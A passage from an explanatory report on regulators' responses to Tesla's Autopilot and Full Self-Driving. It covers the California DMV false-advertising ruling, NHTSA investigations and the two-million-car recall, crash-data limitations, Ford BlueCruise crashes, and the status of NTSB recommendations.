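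The judge proposed suspending both licenses for 30 days but refused restitution because the case had not established a measurable financial loss. The California DMV, which had the final say on the penalty, adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing license, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). If Tesla did not deal with its use of "Autopilot" within 60 days, the DMV would suspend its dealer license for 30 days.

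### What Tesla changed

Tesla changed "Full Self-Driving," the name the judge condemned more severely, to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the spring of 2024, after the accusations but more than a year before the hearing. In its announcement of 16 December 2025, the DMV described the change as one Tesla had already made, so some reports from February 2026 are wrong to present it as a response to the ruling.

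The 60-day deadline therefore concerned only "Autopilot". Electrek reported that Tesla stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026. On 17 February, the DMV confirmed that the company had dropped the term from its California marketing. Tesla kept both licenses and served no suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

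Oddly, Tesla had to give up the name that the judge considered ambiguous but kept "Full Self-Driving", which the judge considered false, with a qualification in brackets. The qualification is better than a disclaimer elsewhere on the website, because anyone who reads the full name also reads the warning. But "full" self-driving that needs supervision is still a contradiction, much like the one the DMV complained of in 2022, and people who shorten the name will usually drop the qualification.

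### The court challenge

On 13 February 2026, four days before the DMV confirmed its compliance, Tesla asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the order. Tesla said the department had "wrongfully and baselessly" labeled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). It wants to regain the right to use both original names. Its main factual argument is that the DMV never proved consumers were actually confused about whether the cars needed a driver.

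That argument is right about a gap in the public evidence, since there are few surveys and most concern "Autopilot". It may matter less in law, because the DMV accused Tesla of making misleading statements and did not base its case on what particular buyers believed. The DMV said it would defend its decision, and there is no known ruling on Tesla's petition as of early December 2026.

Tesla has had more success against its customers. On 16 October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California buyers sue as a class over the company's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The judges found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving'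 False Ad Classes*. The ruling did not decide whether the name is misleading. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider.

Homendy's influence on the California case is doubtful. Neither she nor the NTSB appears in the 2022 dealer accusation or in the DMV's announcements of December 2025 and February 2026. The department had also opened its investigation before she publicly commented on "Full Self-Driving". The judge reached much the same view of the name as she had, but relied on Tesla's advertising and consumer surveys, which the NTSB had not examined.

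## The safeguards: what federal investigators and regulators did next

Homendy could only ask Tesla for better safeguards, but NHTSA could force a recall. NHTSA opened a defect investigation of Autopilot on 13 August 2021, the day Homendy became chair and about five weeks before she criticized the name "Full Self-Driving". It had received 11 reports of Teslas on Autopilot hitting parked emergency vehicles (Krisher, 2024, *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*). In 2020, NHTSA had refused to open such an investigation when the NTSB asked for one in recommendation H-20-2. The NTSB now rates NHTSA's response to that recommendation as acceptable, but the recommendation remains open.

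### Letters and recalls, 2021 to 2023

In late September 2021, Tesla sent its cars a software update that helped Autopilot recognize parked emergency vehicles, but it did not file a recall. NHTSA wrote to the company in October that any manufacturer using an over-the-air update to mitigate a safety defect must also file a recall notice (Morris, 2021, *Safety officials want to know why Tesla didn't issue a recall*). A recall puts the defect on the public record and lets NHTSA check whether the remedy works.

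In a separate letter that month, NHTSA questioned Tesla's terms for FSD beta testers, which limited what they could share about the software. NHTSA relies on drivers' complaints to find defects, and it objected to any agreement that might discourage testers from reporting safety problems. Tesla also wanted to keep its answers about Autopilot secret. Transport Topics reported that NHTSA posted a document showing this hours before Homendy's letter to Musk appeared.

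Version 10.3 of the FSD beta, which Tesla withdrew the day before Homendy's letter, had a fault that gave drivers false collision warnings and could make a car brake for no reason. Tesla fixed it with another update and this time filed a recall, which covered nearly 12,000 cars.

Two larger recalls of the beta followed. In February 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because the software could roll through all-way stops. In February 2023, it recalled about 363,000 because the software could behave unsafely at intersections, for example by going straight from a turn-only lane. These recalls dealt with mistakes in the software's driving. They did not change how the car monitored its driver or restrict the beta to certain roads, so they did little to address Homendy's complaint.

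### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

NHTSA upgraded its Autopilot investigation to an engineering analysis in June 2022 and closed it on 25 April 2024. The closing document, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes reported through August 2023. Investigators set aside 489 of them because there was too little data, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation.

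The remaining 467 crashes fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions. In the other 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer, typically by moving the wheel. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal, and NHTSA thought foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role in them.

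NHTSA concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system was not appropriate for Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities". Autopilot was easier to turn on than other carmakers' systems and took more control of the car, which encouraged drivers to trust it. But it did too little to check that they were still watching the road. NHTSA said this mismatch led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

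This strongly supported Homendy's complaint about driver monitoring. It was also a marked change for NHTSA, which had closed its investigation of the Williston crash in 2017 because Autopilot had performed as designed, but now found fault with the design. The analysis does not show that driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it, since that would require comparing crash rates.

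NHTSA was less clear about operating limits. It wrote that Level 2 cars should have suitable "usage controls", and it noted that drivers had used Autopilot on slippery roads against Tesla's recommendations. But it did not say that the software should be disabled on roads with cross traffic.

### The recall of two million cars

NHTSA began discussing its findings with Tesla in October 2023. On 12 December, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every model it had equipped with any version of Autopilot. It stated in the recall filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA later wrote that its analysis agreed with Tesla's conclusion, but Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla had said in the same filing that it disagreed with NHTSA's findings on driver monitoring.

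The remedy was another software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists its five parts:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers may not realize that Autosteer has switched off | An optional setting turns on Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. If the driver then overrides the steering, cruise control switches off too and the car slows noticeably. |
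| Drivers can turn on Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention requirements when the car approaches traffic controls, such as lights and stop signs |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | More monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers stop paying attention during the trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
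| Alerts are hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the center screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

The change for roads other than highways is the most relevant to H-17-41. Tesla's remedy introduced stricter driver checks near traffic controls but did not prevent drivers from using Autopilot on those roads. The stricter checks would probably have made no difference at Delray Beach, where the truck pulled out of a farm driveway. The recall partly addressed H-17-42 but did very little to address H-17-41.

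### Did the remedy work?

NHTSA opened another investigation the day it closed the Autopilot one, this time into whether the recall had fixed the problem. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports that cars with the update had already been in 20 crashes, spread across all three groups. That count, among two million cars, is not enough to determine whether the update reduced the crash rate, but NHTSA had better reasons to doubt the fix.

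When its engineers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. That is weak evidence about cars whose cameras can see the driver, but a driver who wants to avoid monitoring can cover the camera. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could reverse it, even while driving. Tesla had also changed the extra monitoring that followed activation.

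Tesla had meanwhile issued separate updates to reduce hydroplaning crashes and collisions in high-speed turn lanes. NHTSA asked why Tesla had left them out of the recall, much as it had asked about the emergency-vehicle update in 2021.

Phil Koopman, an automated driving safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Krisher that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy". The optional setting was weak, which supports his view, although NHTSA had only asked questions at that point. Missy Cummings of George Mason University doubted that any driver monitor could be enough, because a driver can face the road and still be "a million miles away". If she is right, limits on where a system works matter more, because they do not depend on the driver's attention.

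The latest known document in the inquiry is a memo of 21 August 2024, in which NHTSA gave Tesla another week to answer one of the agency's questions. As of early December 2026, no known public record shows that NHTSA has closed the inquiry or required a second remedy. Nearly 99 percent of the recalled cars had received the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), so the remaining question is how well the update works.

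### The investigations of FSD

NHTSA excluded the FSD beta and FSD (Supervised) from its inquiry into the Autopilot remedy, but it has investigated them separately. In October 2024, it began examining crashes in sun glare, fog and other conditions that reduce the cameras' visibility. FSD relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began dropping radar in 2021 and added software meant to detect when the cameras' view deteriorates and warn the driver.

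NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine such crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla began work on an improved version in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes.

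On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. The investigation now covers 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million, and NHTSA must complete this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. Investigators will study the improved warning software and six more incidents that may be related, NHTSA wrote when it opened the analysis (2026).

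This investigation is closer to H-17-41 than the Autopilot recall was, because it concerns conditions in which the system itself works badly. NHTSA had told the NTSB in 2020 that weather and traffic varied too much for a single test of operating limits. It is now examining whether the software detects when its cameras can't see properly and warns the driver in time, but it is still not asking Tesla to block FSD in fog. Even if the driver decides where a Level 2 system is suitable, as Tesla holds, the driver needs that warning, because a person may see well enough in conditions where a camera can't.

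In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation, covering 2.88 million cars, after reports that FSD had broken traffic laws. The agency said FSD had "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws", according to Sriram and Shepardson. The reports described 58 incidents, with more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Like the recalls of 2022 and 2023, this case is mainly about how the software drives. NHTSA is also investigating gaps in Tesla's crash reporting, Electrek reported. None of these investigations is known to have led to a recall by early December 2026.

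### Crash counts and the Katy crash

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. According to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla reported 236 crashes for July 2026, its highest monthly total, four of them fatal. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths in November.

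NHTSA does not collect the miles driven with each system, so a rise in these numbers may simply reflect heavier use of the software rather than greater danger. The numbers also can't be used to compare Tesla fairly with other carmakers. Tesla filed about 85 percent of all Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, but its cars usually notify the company of a crash automatically. Ford learned of one fatal crash from an online forum and of another from the NTSB, about a month late. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes.

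Tesla's favorable safety statistics are also hard to interpret. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Markey and Blumenthal objected that Tesla had compared crashes in which its own cars' airbags deployed with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category. Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with the average car on US roads, which is much older. The senators asked NHTSA to require carmakers to report miles driven, repeating a request the NTSB made in 2017.

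Lambert noted that Tesla redacts three important fields in its crash reports: the description of what happened, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's operating limits. Without the last field, outsiders can't tell how often the misuse that H-17-41 was meant to prevent still contributes to crashes.

A report that FSD (Supervised) was on during a crash does not establish that it caused the crash, as a case in Katy, Texas, shows. On 19 June 2026, a Model 3 left a residential street at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver said the car had been driving itself. In July, the NTSB reported that FSD (Supervised) had been on but that the driver "manually overrode" it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026).

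That preliminary finding supported Tesla's account of the crash. It did not explain why the driver pressed the pedal, and the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause. Still, the crash is poor evidence for Homendy's complaint, since neither better monitoring of the driver's attention nor restricting the system to certain types of road is designed to stop a driver from accelerating.

### Ford's crashes and the call for federal requirements

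The two Ford crashes in the NTSB's March 2026 report involved BlueCruise, the company's hands-free Level 2 system. Three people died when the cars ran into stationary vehicles on highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024. The board again found that drivers had relied too much on automation. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Homendy linked the Ford crashes to the four earlier Tesla crashes. She added that she avoids lane-centering in her own Subaru because "I will get distracted."

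The Ford cases are a harder test of the NTSB's position than the Tesla ones, because Ford had already adopted much of what the agency wanted. Its cars monitored the driver with a camera, and the hands-free mode worked only on selected highways. The NTSB praised both features. But the crashes happened on those highways, and weaknesses in the camera system let drivers remain inattentive.

In San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds, in three glances of at most 0.4 seconds each. He had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds and had received two alerts. Euro NCAP, a European car safety rating program, requires top-rated cars to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds in 30. Ford's system did not add up short glances away from the road in this way.

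The Philadelphia crash had other causes. The driver was impaired by alcohol, was probably using a phone, and was traveling at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB also blamed Ford for letting the system run at that speed there.

These crashes weaken the claim that a camera and a map would have solved Tesla's problem, and they support specifying how well the safeguards must work. In H-26-4, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2 driving. The monitors would have to add up short glances and tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. Unlike the 2017 recommendations, such a rule would bind Tesla whether or not it answered the NTSB's letters.

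The NTSB also asked for better crash data and for federal guidelines on Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds. It did not ask for a federal rule limiting these systems to certain types of road, even though it approved of Ford's restriction. "We cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology," Homendy said in the NTSB's 2026 news release.

In letters sent in April 2026, the NTSB asked for replies within 90 days, but there is no known record of NHTSA adopting the new requirements. NHTSA was already studying driver monitoring, though in 2025 it had dropped a plan to consider requiring cars to record more data on partial automation. The European Union has moved faster, and since July 2026 it has required all new cars to have a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns of distraction.

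### The status of H-17-41 and H-17-42

The NTSB's recommendation H-17-42, on sensing the driver's engagement, was still open in March 2026. The agency rated five carmakers' responses acceptable and one unacceptable. It did not name the carmaker with the unacceptable rating, but it is almost certainly Tesla, which had the only such rating in February 2021.

The status of H-17-41, the recommendation on operating limits, is less certain. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists it next to a note about a September 2024 closure, but the note appears to concern only H-17-43, a related recommendation. The last known rating of H-17-41 for Tesla is "Open—Unacceptable Response", from February 2021.
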